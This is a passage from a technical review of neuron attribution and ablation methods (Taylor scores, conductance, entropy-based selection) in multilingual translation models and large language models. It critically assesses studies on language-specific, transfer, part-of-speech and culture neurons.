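This is exact because adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over a limited number of points. For neuron B, three evenly spaced points already give 0.65 and ten give 0.69.

For one neuron, a single ablation run gives the same number more directly. This method saves work only when all the neurons in a layer shrink towards zero together, because each backward pass then gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer. The neurons' shares add up to the loss from zeroing the layer, but a neuron's share is no longer the effect of ablating it alone. In the earlier example $y = a \times b$ with $a = b = 1$, each neuron gets a share of one half, although zeroing either would remove the entire output.

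Neuron conductance shrinks the model's input instead of its neurons. The input moves from an empty starting point ($\alpha = 0$) to the real sentence ($\alpha = 1$), and each neuron's activation changes along the way. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log probability of the correct word, then

$$\text{conductance}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

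Conductance credits a neuron only where its activation is changing and the output responds to that change. In a simple example, an input $x$ grows from 0 to 3, a neuron computes $h = \max(0, x-1)$, and the output is $F = \min(h, 1)$. The neuron is inactive until $x = 1$. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, its activation and the output both rise by 1. After that, only the activation rises. The conductance is 1, which equals the drop in output if the neuron were ablated. The Taylor score is zero because the gradient is zero at the real input, $x = 3$.

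Conductance requires choosing a starting point, and it isn't obvious what to use as an empty source sentence. Both methods also need a forward and a backward pass for every point on the path, so using 50 points takes 50 times as much computation as the Taylor score. In a Transformer, much of the input's influence bypasses any given layer's feed-forward neurons, so their conductances don't add up to the whole change in output. The main studies of multilingual translation models have used the Taylor score or no gradient at all.

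### General and language-specific neurons

A standard multilingual translation model shares all its parameters among its languages, and a marker at the start of the source sentence names the language to translate into. Sharing helps languages with little training data, but a change that improves one language can make another worse, which researchers call interference. Earlier remedies added modules for each language or direction, so the model grew with every addition. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, divided up the neurons that the model already had:

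1. Train an ordinary multilingual Transformer on all the data.
2. Compute every neuron's Taylor score for each language pair, counting Italian to English and English to Italian as two pairs.
3. In each layer, label as general the 90% of neurons with the highest average score over all pairs.
4. Assign each remaining neuron to every pair for which it scores more than 70% of its own maximum.
5. Continue training on the same data. For each sentence, zero the language-specific neurons that don't belong to its pair, and do the same later when translating.

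A neuron that scores 0.30 for English–Romanian, 0.24 for Romanian–Italian and 0.10 for Italian–English has a threshold of 0.21, so step 4 assigns it to the first two pairs. The division also covers the attention parts of each layer, so "neuron" here doesn't only mean a feed-forward unit.

The score for pair $m$ is an average over its $T_m$ training examples:

$$\Theta^m(i) = \frac{1}{T_m}\sum_t \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right|$$

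The score averages absolute values, so it measures how much a neuron influences the loss, whether that influence is helpful or harmful. If zeroing a neuron would raise the loss by 0.1 on half of the examples and lower it by 0.1 on the rest, the score is 0.1, although ablation would leave the average loss unchanged.

Xie and colleagues justify dropping the second-order term by arguing that the model's $\max(0, \cdot)$ function keeps the first derivative nearly constant, so the second derivative is close to zero by the end of training. This argument is weak because the loss itself is curved. Neuron B above gets a bad estimate even though its effect on $z$ is linear.

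The labels "general" and "language-specific" can also be misleading. Step 3 selects the neurons with the highest average importance as general, so the language-specific group is the least important tenth of each layer. A neuron that is vital for Finnish and useless for other languages can still average high enough to count as general, and a neuron that matters to no language is labeled language-specific.

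### Gains without extra parameters

Xie and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first, IWSLT-17, has eight directions among English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch, with 217,500 to 237,200 sentence pairs for each pair of languages. The second comes from the proceedings of the European Parliament and goes from English into 12 languages, with 600,000 sentence pairs each. They also ran the method with a simpler score, the average absolute activation, which needs no gradient. The table gives average BLEU:

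| System | 8 directions | Parameters | 12 directions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate model for each direction | 27.04 | 466M | 35.70 | 747M |
| ordinary multilingual model | 28.87 | 65M | 36.26 | 90M |
| with target-specific attention | 29.43 | 121M | 36.43 | 274M |
| with adapters (small added layers) | 29.65 | 77M | 36.49 | 110M |
| neurons divided by activation size | 29.89 | 65M | 36.66 | 90M |
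| neurons divided by Taylor score | 30.12 | 65M | 36.58 | 90M |

The division outperforms both kinds of added module without adding parameters. It gains 1.25 points over the ordinary multilingual model on the first dataset but only 0.32 on the second. Xie and colleagues write that their method exceeds this baseline for all 12 target languages, but in their results the Taylor version is slightly behind it for Slovak and Swedish, as is the activation version for Czech. A larger model with 3,000 feed-forward neurons per layer beats the baseline for every language, but it has 12 million more parameters.

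Using the gradient makes little difference. The Taylor score beats plain activation size by 0.23 points on one dataset and trails it by 0.08 on the other. Either the two scores pick similar neurons, or the choice of neurons doesn't matter much.

The size of the general group made some difference. The average on the first dataset was 29.94 with 80% general neurons and 29.64 with 95%. Assigning neurons by language pair worked better than assigning them by source or target language. The worst variant assigned encoder neurons by source language and decoder neurons by target language, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this makes the encoder and decoder fit together badly.

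### Similar languages, similar profiles

When the Taylor scores of neurons in the sixth encoder and decoder layers are plotted side by side, those for English–Spanish and English–Portuguese rise and fall together, but those for English–Finnish show no obvious relation to either. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related Romance languages, while Finnish belongs to another language family. Xie and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can capture features that similar languages share.

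This is plausible, and the encoder result is more interesting. All three pairs have English as the source, so the encoder's profiles can differ only because of the language marker, the choice of sentences, and what the decoder needs. But the evidence is plots for three pairs, with no correlation coefficient.

A similar plot for the other dataset shows many neurons with a high peak for Romanian–Italian or English–Romanian and almost none for Italian–English. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that few neurons are specific to Italian–English, and suggest that this is why the pair gained less from the method. A simpler explanation for the missing peaks may be that the baseline translates Italian–English much better than the other two pairs (37.55 BLEU against about 24), since gradients tend to be smaller where the loss is low. The paper doesn't mention normalizing scores across pairs, so an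 easy pair could seem to have few specific neurons only because all its scores are low.

Language pairs also share many of the language-specific neurons. In the attention parts of the model, each pair uses nearly all of them, so the division changes very little there. In the feed-forward parts, the average pair uses a smaller share of them in deeper layers. Over whole layers, sharing is highest in the middle of both the encoder and the decoder.

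Finally, Xie and colleagues erased neurons from the retrained model. Zeroing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by about 15 to 20 BLEU points. Zeroing half of the neurons assigned to one pair hurt that pair badly and the others only slightly. They take these results as a sign that the two groups hold general and language-specific knowledge, but neither result establishes this. The first erasure removes 18% of all neurons, while erasing half of the entire language-specific group would remove only 5%. The second result partly follows from the design, because the model already zeroes a pair's own neurons when it translates other pairs, so erasing them can't affect pairs that never use them.

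### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, wanted to know whether such a division exists before anyone imposes it. They looked only at feed-forward neurons and counted how often each is active (above zero) in an ordinary multilingual model. This takes forward passes alone. For each direction, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the validation sentences.
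2. For each sentence, mark every neuron that is active on at least one token.
3. Count the sentences in which each neuron was active.
4. In each layer, take neurons in order of their counts until they account for a share $k$ of the layer's total, usually 95%.

Suppose a layer has five neurons with counts of 100, 80, 60, 8 and 2. The total is 250, so 95% is 237.5. The first three counts add up to 240, so those three neurons become the "specialized" set for that direction.

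The count doesn't measure how strong an activation is or how it affects the output. A neuron that responds only to full stops would be active in nearly every sentence and rank near the top for every language. So the specialized neurons are those that are regularly active for a given translation direction, and many of them are just as active for other directions. The set is most useful for identifying the neurons it excludes, which are not regularly active for that direction.

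Tan and colleagues applied this to EC30, a collection of 61 million sentence pairs between English and 30 languages from five families. Ten of the languages have 100,000 sentence pairs each, Hausa has 334,000, nine have one million each, and ten have five million each.

 The model has 4,096 neurons in each of its 12 feed-forward layers. To compare two directions with specialized sets $S_i$ and $S_j$, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either:

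$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

In the first decoder layer, target languages from the same family generally overlap more than languages from different families. This holds even for Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. Maltese, a relative of Arabic, also overlaps noticeably with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. Tan and colleagues also clustered the languages using the overlaps alone, and the resulting tree largely matched the real language families, which is much stronger evidence than three plotted profiles.

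They also found that overlaps between source languages grow from layer to layer in the encoder, and that overlaps between target languages shrink in the decoder. They suggest that encoder neurons become less language-specific as the model moves from different scripts towards meaning, and that the opposite happens in the decoder.

Part of this pattern may come from the size of the sets. If the sets for two directions were each a random share $s$ of a layer's neurons, their expected overlap would be about $s/(2-s)$, which is 0.43 for sets of 60% and 0.82 for sets of 90%. Tan and colleagues report that the sets grow through the encoder and shrink through the decoder, so overlaps would rise and fall even if the choice of neurons had nothing to do with language. Subtracting the chance value in each layer would show how much of the trend remains. This objection applies less to the family pattern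 within a single layer.

### Training with masks

The second half of the study uses these sets to train the model further. For direction $t$, a mask $m^t$ contains 1 for each specialized neuron and 0 for the others, and multiplies the first weight matrix of the feed-forward part:

$$\text{FFN}(H) = \sigma\bigl(H\,(m^t \odot W_1)\bigr)\,W_2$$

$H$ holds the incoming vectors, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and the formula omits constants. A neuron with a mask value of 0 for a translation direction receives no input, so it contributes nothing in that direction, and its incoming weights don't change while the model trains on it. All other parameters remain shared. The same masks apply during translation.

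The table shows changes in BLEU from the original multilingual model. LaSS is an earlier method that trains a copy of the model on each direction and uses the result to decide which parameters to keep for that direction.

| Method | All 60 directions | High-resource, out of English | Low-resource, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| further training without masks | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| random masks | −0.2 | +0.9 | −1.5 |
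| LaSS | +0.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 |
| adapters for each direction | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| masks from activity counts | +1.3 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The activity masks give the best average and help both groups, whereas LaSS helps the high-resource languages but hurts the others. Finding the neurons also took only five minutes, compared with 33 hours for LaSS, while the adapters added 87% more parameters.

The gain also appeared in other checks. Three random seeds gave average gains of 1.2 to 1.3 points, and the gain was statistically significant in 59 of the 60 translation directions, all except English–Hausa. Scores on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, rose by 0.9 points. Wider and deeper models gained about a point, as did a model with the GeLU activation function. GeLU's values can be negative, so for that model Tan and colleagues counted everything at or below zero as inactive.

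Masks reduce interference but don't remove it. For five high-resource languages, the ordinary multilingual model scored 3.7 points below separate models when translating out of English, and the masked model still scored 1.9 points below them.

On a smaller dataset with eight languages, the masks improved translation into English by 1.7 BLEU points and translation out of English by only 0.3. The relative size of the first gain is unclear because the published paper gives an average baseline of 11.2 BLEU for translation into English and the preprint by Tan and colleagues gives 24.7. Both list identical gains for every language, so one of the baselines is presumably wrong.

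### What better training says about a ranking

Both studies cite better translations as evidence for their method of choosing neurons. But the extra training and the language separation itself also affect the final score, and only controls can distinguish these effects from the effect of neuron choice.

Tan and colleagues also trained further without masks, which had very little effect. Xie and colleagues don't report such a run, so some of their 1.25-point gain may come from training longer. They compare several ways of assigning neurons but don't report a random division.

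In translation from English into high-resource languages, random masks gained 0.9 points, half as much as the activity masks and three times as much as training without masks. So in these directions, giving each language its own subset of neurons helps even when the subset is chosen at random. Random masks noticeably hurt translation from low-resource languages into English, perhaps because related languages no longer shared the same neurons.

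Beating random masks still doesn't prove that the chosen neurons are specific to a language. According to the preprint, each random mask keeps 70% of the neurons. The 30% it removes are bound to include some that the direction uses all the time. The activity masks remove only neurons that are rarely active, so they could do better just because they do less damage. Two further controls would help, but Tan and colleagues report neither. One is to give all directions the same mask, based on activity over all languages. The other is to swap masks, so that German trains with the Hindi mask and Hindi with the German one. Either control would still spare many of the busiest neurons, so if it did as well as the real masks, the match between neuron and language would not explain the gain.

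Masks may also help by making the model smaller. On the eight-language dataset, removing three layers from both the encoder and the decoder raised the average score into English from 11.2 to 12.4, which suggests that the full model was overfitting. Masks do more than shrink the model, though, since they added another 1.8 points to the shallower one. On EC30, masks still added 0.6 points when they switched off 70% to 83% of the feed-forward weights. The model evidently adapts well to very different selections, so a good final score is only weak evidence that any particular selection is right.

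The results for unseen language combinations point more towards a real match. Every sentence pair in EC30 includes English, so the model never trains on German to Hindi, for example. For that direction, Tan and colleagues combined the encoder mask from German–English with the decoder mask from English–Hindi. Across 870 such combinations, the average gain was 3.1 BLEU points, and the number of directions that scored at least 5 BLEU rose from 37 to 381. The translations are still poor, and the comparison includes no random masks. The gain may come from the decoder mask steering the model towards the right output language, which would require the mask to carry information about that language.

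Neither study reports a direct test of its ranking. Such a test would take the original model, without further training, zero the neurons that score highest for one language but not for another, and compare how much translation quality drops for each language. Xie and colleagues erased neurons only after retraining, when the model had already learned to rely on the division of neurons.

### Taylor scores when language models learn to translate

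Later studies use the same score to decide which parts of a general language model to train for translation. In *LANDeRMT*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used two models of about 7 billion parameters. They picked the four layers with the largest change in average activation from one layer to the next, then computed Taylor scores for the feed-forward neurons in those layers. They labelled neurons language-specific if their scores varied a lot between languages and general if their scores varied little.

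Variance is a questionable measure of specificity because it grows with the size of the scores. A neuron with scores of 10 and 12 for two languages has a variance of 1, while one with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 has a variance of only 0.04. The first would count as more specific, even though the second is five times as important for one language as for the other. Xie and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by comparing each score with the neuron's own maximum.

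In four directions between English and French or Chinese, Zhu and colleagues compared different choices of what to train in the BLOOM model. The averages here are calculated from their four scores:

| Trained parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| language-specific neurons only | 20.8 |
| all neurons in the four layers | 25.5 |
| general neurons only | 26.1 |
| both groups, with a weighting between them | 28.3 |

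The full method scores highest on average, but for English to Chinese it scores lower than training all neurons in the four layers (22.5 against 22.8). It also adds a mechanism that weights the two groups, so the table doesn't isolate the contribution of the labels. None of the four settings divides the neurons at random.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MLAS-LoRA*, include a comparison much closer to the missing one. They transfer parameters from a large "teacher" model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to a "student" with 2 billion. The student's own weights $W$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction, a method known as LoRA:

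$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are small, narrow matrices. Dong and colleagues compute Taylor scores in the teacher on 1,000 sentences per translation direction, extract the parts of its weight matrices that belong to high-scoring neurons, and use them to initialize $B$ and $A$. All language pairs share one correction, and each pair also has its own.

They then varied the starting values. These are averages over English to Czech, German, Estonian and Finnish, calculated from the published scores:

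| Corrections and starting values | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| one shared correction, random values | 14.8 |
| one per pair, random values | 15.6 |
| one per pair, from random teacher layers | 14.9 |
| one per pair, from selected layers, groups not separated | 16.1 |
| one per pair, from language-specific neurons in selected layers | 16.8 |
| one per pair, from general neurons in selected layers | 17.0 |
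| full method, shared and per pair | 17.9 |

Separate corrections help a little even with random values, much as random masks helped some directions in EC30. Weights copied from random teacher layers do worse than random values, so copying from a larger model isn't enough by itself. Choosing the layers adds 1.1 points, and separating the neurons adds up to 0.9 more. This is fairly good evidence that the selection finds useful weights.

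It is much weaker evidence for the labels "general" and "language-specific". A correction for a single language pair does slightly better when it starts from general neurons than from neurons specific to that pair. The labelling rule may be the reason. Dong and colleagues call a neuron general if its highest score for any pair is below 0.2, and language-specific if that score is above 0.2. The rule separates strong neurons from weak ones, regardless of language, so a neuron that scores 0.5 for every pair is labelled language-specific, and one that hardly matters to any pair is labelled general.

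## Neuron ablation in language models that translate

A general language model translates only when prompted, for example with "Translate from English to Spanish" followed by a sentence. The neurons it uses to translate also help it answer questions and summarize reports. It can therefore write a good translation in the wrong language, which a model trained only for English–Spanish would not do. Researchers rank and ablate neurons in these models much as they do in dedicated translation models. But several of their best-controlled experiments measure next-word prediction or question answering, so those results are only indirect evidence about translation.

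In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, each feed-forward activation is a product of two numbers:

$$a_j = \phi(w_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

The function $\phi$ is a smooth version of $\max(0, \cdot)$ that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Researchers call the first factor the gate. Some studies treat the gate as the neuron, while others use the second factor or the product. This choice makes no difference for ablation, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole contribution. It does affect how neurons are ranked and what happens when researchers set a neuron to a nonzero value. If they fix the gate at 2, for example, the contribution still varies with the second factor and can change sign.

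### Sorting neurons by language

A widely used method for language models, which *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced, compares each neuron's activity across languages:

1. Run text in each language through the model, and let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron's gate is above zero.
2. Divide each share by their sum, so that the results $p'_k$ add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages:

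$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

4. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, typically the bottom 1%, provided that they are active often enough in at least one language.

Here are four invented neurons, with their activity in each language:

| Neuron | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 68% | 0.59 |
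| C | 2% | 38% | 38% | 2% | 0.89 |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.59 |

Neuron A has the highest entropy possible with four languages. Neuron D is as concentrated in Chinese as neuron B, but the condition in step 4 removes it because it is almost never active. Like the counts that Tan and colleagues used, the method does not account for an activation's strength or its effect on the output.

The entropy also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Without Spanish, neuron C's entropy falls to 0.38 and neuron B's to 0.41, so C now looks specific to Portuguese, slightly more so than B is to Chinese. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, point this out and propose instead counting how often a neuron exceeds the 90th percentile of its activations. The printed formula takes that percentile from the same neuron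 and language, so every neuron would score 10%. Presumably their code uses a common threshold. The two methods picked largely different neurons, which is a reason to be careful about calling either set "the language-specific neurons" of a model.

Related languages share many of these neurons, as they do in dedicated translation models. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, found overlaps between Indonesian and Malay, among French, Italian and Portuguese, and between Haitian Creole and French. More surprisingly, they also found overlaps among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which have little in common except that models are trained on little text in them. The overlap may arise because models split words from such languages into many short pieces, and some of the shared neurons may respond to those pieces.

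### Into a shared region and out again

*Language-Specific Neurons* reports that zeroing a language's neurons severely damages the model's ability to understand and write that language. This result doesn't explain what the neurons do. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that some neurons move a sentence's vectors from one region to another. On their account, the vectors for sentences in different languages start in separate regions, move in the middle layers into a shared region where the model works with their meaning, and move in the last layers to the region of the output language. Feed-forward neurons could cause these moves because each one adds a fixed vector $v_j$, scaled by its activation.

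The experiments covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, with English as the anchor of the shared region. In all three models, sentences resembled their translations more than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Japanese and Korean never merged completely with English.

To find the neurons responsible, Tezuka and Inoue first located the regions. They took the vector at the last token of 1,000 sentences in a language and averaged these vectors layer by layer, which gives the centre of that language's region. Averaging the vectors of English sentences and their translations gives the centre of the shared region. They then scored each neuron by how far it alone turns a vector towards a centre $C$:

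$$\text{Score}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl[\cos(x_k + a_{j,k}v_j,\; C) - \cos(x_k,\; C)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward part, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If $x = (1, 0)$ and $C$ points along $(1, 1)$, the cosine is 0.71. A neuron that adds $(0, 0.5)$ raises the cosine to 0.95, so it scores the difference, 0.24. A neuron that adds $(0.5, 0)$ scores zero because it lengthens the vector without changing its direction.

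Type 1 neurons move a sentence into the shared region. Tezuka and Inoue looked for them in layers 1 to 20, using the shared centre. Type 2 neurons move the sentence out to a language's own region, so they looked for these in layers 21 to 32, using that language's centre. For each language, they kept the top 1,000 neurons of each type, about 0.2% of Llama's feed-forward neurons.

Zeroing the top 1,000 Type 1 neurons sharply reduced the difference in similarity between translation pairs and unrelated pairs. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers then asked the models factual questions, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The table covers questions on which the intact model scored above 0.5:

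| Language | Llama 3, intact | Type 1 zeroed | Random zeroed | Mistral, intact | Type 1 zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.72 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 | 0.72 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

The same tendency appeared in Aya Expanse and on a harder reasoning test. The Type 1 neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the order of the languages doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The largest losses are for Italian and Dutch, which Tezuka and Inoue found to be close to English throughout. Under the hypothesis, Japanese and Korean should lose the most because they start furthest from English.

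Many Type 1 neurons may do something more general. The lists for any two languages overlap considerably, and zeroing another language's Type 1 neurons displaced the vectors about as much as zeroing the language's own. In Llama, the average vector after zeroing bore almost no resemblance to the normal one (cosines between −0.19 and 0.09), whereas in Mistral and Aya Expanse the cosine stayed above 0.8. Random neurons are also a lenient control, because a neuron scores highly only if its contribution is big enough to turn the vector, and most random neurons probably contribute little. Random neurons with equally large contributions would be a fairer comparison.

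The evidence is better for Type 2 neurons than for Type 1. In Llama, zeroing the Japanese Type 2 neurons reduced the cosine similarity between the normal and altered Japanese averages to 0.39, while zeroing those of the other three languages left it between 0.52 and 0.78. The activity of Type 2 neurons also depends more on the language. In Llama, whether a sentence was in the target language explained 16% to 25% of the variance in their activity. For Type 1 neurons, it explained 16% for Japanese but only 3% to 5% for the other languages.

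Tezuka and Inoue also had the models write short texts with the neurons switched off. Without Type 1 neurons, Llama produced gibberish. Without Type 2 neurons, it often did too, but sometimes it wrote a coherent answer in a different language. Mistral sometimes switched from Italian to English, and Aya Expanse mixed languages in some answers. One would expect this if Type 2 neurons select the output language after the model has determined the content. The evidence is informal, though, because the researchers judged 50 texts per language and setting themselves, used machine translation for the three languages they don't know well, and give examples rather than counts.

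They didn't test translation. If the account is right, switching off the Spanish Type 2 neurons while a model translates "The committee published its report" into Spanish should produce an accurate sentence in Portuguese or English more often than a bad sentence in Spanish.

### Setting language neurons during translation

Rahmanisa and colleagues tried the opposite intervention and measured translation. They found language-specific neurons with the entropy score in six models, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs v3 families. While a model translated from English, they set each neuron of the target language to the highest average activation it had reached in any sentence of that language. One prompt named the target language, and the other asked only for a translation "into the target language". These are the average changes in BLEU, calculated from their scores for 16 languages:

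| Model | Language named | Language not named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.2 | +8.6 |
| SeaLLMs 1.5B | −0.2 | +6.4 |
| SeaLLMs 7B | −0.6 | +10.1 |

The gains on the right are large because the models start with BLEU scores near zero. Without the name of the target language, a model can't determine which language to write. For French, SeaLLMs 7B rose from 0.3 to 25.0 BLEU, compared with 30.5 when it was given the name "French". The neurons thus produced most of the improvement that naming French did, which is good evidence that they influence the choice of language.

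When the language was named, scores fell in 66 of 96 cases. The changes ranged from +4.7 for Turkish in Qwen2.5 7B to −6.0 for Turkish in Gemma 2 9B. The small averages may understate or overstate the effect, because some baselines look wrong. For example, SeaLLMs 7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scores 30.0 for Indonesian but 0.6 for Vietnamese. Still, nothing here suggests that setting these neurons improves a model's translation when the language is named.

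The experiment also shows that a steering score can be misleading. In a separate test, Rahmanisa and colleagues gave the smaller models incomplete factual sentences and compared the probabilities of the answer in two languages. They counted the intervention as a success if it shifted the balance towards the target language at all. The average success rate was above 90%. Gemma 2 2B scored 100% when steered from Indonesian to Thai, yet its unnamed translations into Thai gained only 0.06 BLEU.

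In the same test, setting that model's English neurons to zero shifted every Indonesian sentence towards English, although ablating them should do the reverse. The shape of $\phi$ may explain this. If a gate is normally slightly negative on Indonesian text, setting it to zero slightly increases the neuron's activation. Setting the neurons to a low percentile of their activations instead reduced the success rate to 10%. Zero can evidently be a poor replacement value for these neurons, as it could be for LSTM neurons.

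Setting one language's neurons also affects other languages. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, when the target language was not named, setting Malay neurons raised the score for Indonesian and vice versa, and setting French or Italian neurons raised the score for Portuguese. A translation into Malay shares many words with an Indonesian reference, which raises its BLEU score, so a higher Indonesian score needn't mean better Indonesian. The harm was clearer on a test of commonsense reasoning, where setting another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average, while setting the test language's own neurons changed it by about a point or less in either direction.

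*Language Arithmetics* (2025) combined ablation with activation in Llama 3.1 8B, across 21 languages. Switching off the neurons of the input language while activating those of the desired one forced the output language more reliably than activation alone. Adding a value to each neuron also worked better than replacing its activation, probably because adding disturbs the model less. The method was more successful for languages with a lot of training data, such as Chinese and German. The success rate measures only whether the model writes in the desired language, so a high rate doesn't imply a good translation.

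Two studies of translation ablate attention heads, the units that move information between words, rather than neurons. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing the heads with the greatest influence on translation lowered BLEU for all eight target languages in both models. The loss was about twice that from removing random heads in the same layers, a much narrower gap than in the experiments on neurons. The chosen heads also contributed to tasks in a single language. *Translation Heads* (2026) removes varying shares of "translation heads" and "language heads", and reports translation quality separately from the share of outputs in the right language. Studies of neurons would benefit from reporting the two separately as well, since a BLEU score near zero could mean either nonsense or a perfect translation into the wrong language.

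### Little benefit for other tasks

If language-specific neurons held a model's competence in a language, strengthening them might help where the model is weak. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained each model on a task in English, tested it in other languages, and set the neurons of the test language to various typical values. These are the results for Llama with neurons chosen by entropy. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD asks questions about a passage:

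| Test | Language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, % correct | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, % exact answers | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

Overwriting language-specific neurons produced a few small gains and some severe losses. Training only those neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues suggest that language-specific neurons are polysemantic and also necessary for the task, so overwriting them destroys information.

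They also conclude that zeroing the neurons makes a model worse at predicting text without a matching loss on tasks. This holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where zeroing lowered scores by 9 to 23 points. (Zeroing neurons chosen by their own selection method barely changed Llama's XQuAD scores.) XNLI requires only a choice among three labels, whereas XQuAD requires the exact words of an answer in the test language. This difference may matter for translation, which is closer to XQuAD, so the XNLI results are weak evidence that a model could translate without these neurons.

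### Neurons for parts of speech

Researchers have sorted neurons in these models by part of speech as well as by language. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched Llama 3 8B for neurons that help to choose a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. They used the beginnings of English sentences, keeping only those for which another language model's ten completions all started with the same part of speech as the original continuation.

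They computed integrated gradients for every feed-forward neuron and noted which neurons were in the top 5% of their layer for each sentence. In each layer, they kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech. A chi-squared test then removed neurons that appeared equally readily for all four:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

$O_i$ is how often the neuron appeared for category $i$, and $E_i$ is how often it would appear if the category made no difference. Suppose a neuron appears 100 times: 70 for nouns, 20 for verbs, 6 for adjectives and 4 for adverbs. Given the mix of sentences, the expected counts are about 42, 42, 10 and 6. The sum is 33, far above the cut-off of 7.8, so the neuron is kept.

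This left 5,228 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%. The researchers zeroed all of them and counted how often the predicted next word changed its part of speech, with 200 test sentences per category. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random neurons in each layer:

| Original prediction | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
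| adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

This experiment includes the comparison with random neurons that the early translation studies lacked, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But it doesn't establish that the neurons are specialized for grammar, because all of them strongly influence the next word, whereas most random neurons have little influence. Removing any 5,228 influential neurons might garble the prediction, and a garbled prediction will often have a different part of speech. A stricter control would zero equally influential neurons that failed the chi-squared test. Another useful test would zero only the verb neurons and check whether this disrupts predictions of verbs more than predictions of nouns.

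A second result is that a classifier can predict the part of speech from 97 neurons in the last layer with 91% accuracy. This is weaker than it sounds because the classifier uses which of those neurons have high attribution scores, not their activations. The scores measure influence on the word the model predicts, so they may already reflect what kind of word it is.

The findings may not transfer directly to translation, where the model has more information than in these tests. After "El comité publicó su", for example, both the Spanish words so far and the English source indicate that a noun should follow.

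### Culture, language and perplexity

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the entropy score to separate language from culture. They assembled 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey answers, stories, dialogues and other texts from six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They computed the entropy across languages using Wikipedia, and across cultures using the new collection. They call neurons specific to a culture but not to its language "pure culture neurons." These made up an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

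To test them, they zeroed each group and measured perplexity on new text. If a model gives the correct next word the probability $p_t$ at each of $T$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Bigr)$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Zeroing a culture's neurons raised perplexity on texts from that culture and had little effect on texts from other cultures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pure culture neurons alone accounted for about 76% of the increase. Zeroing random groups of neurons of the same size had a negligible effect.

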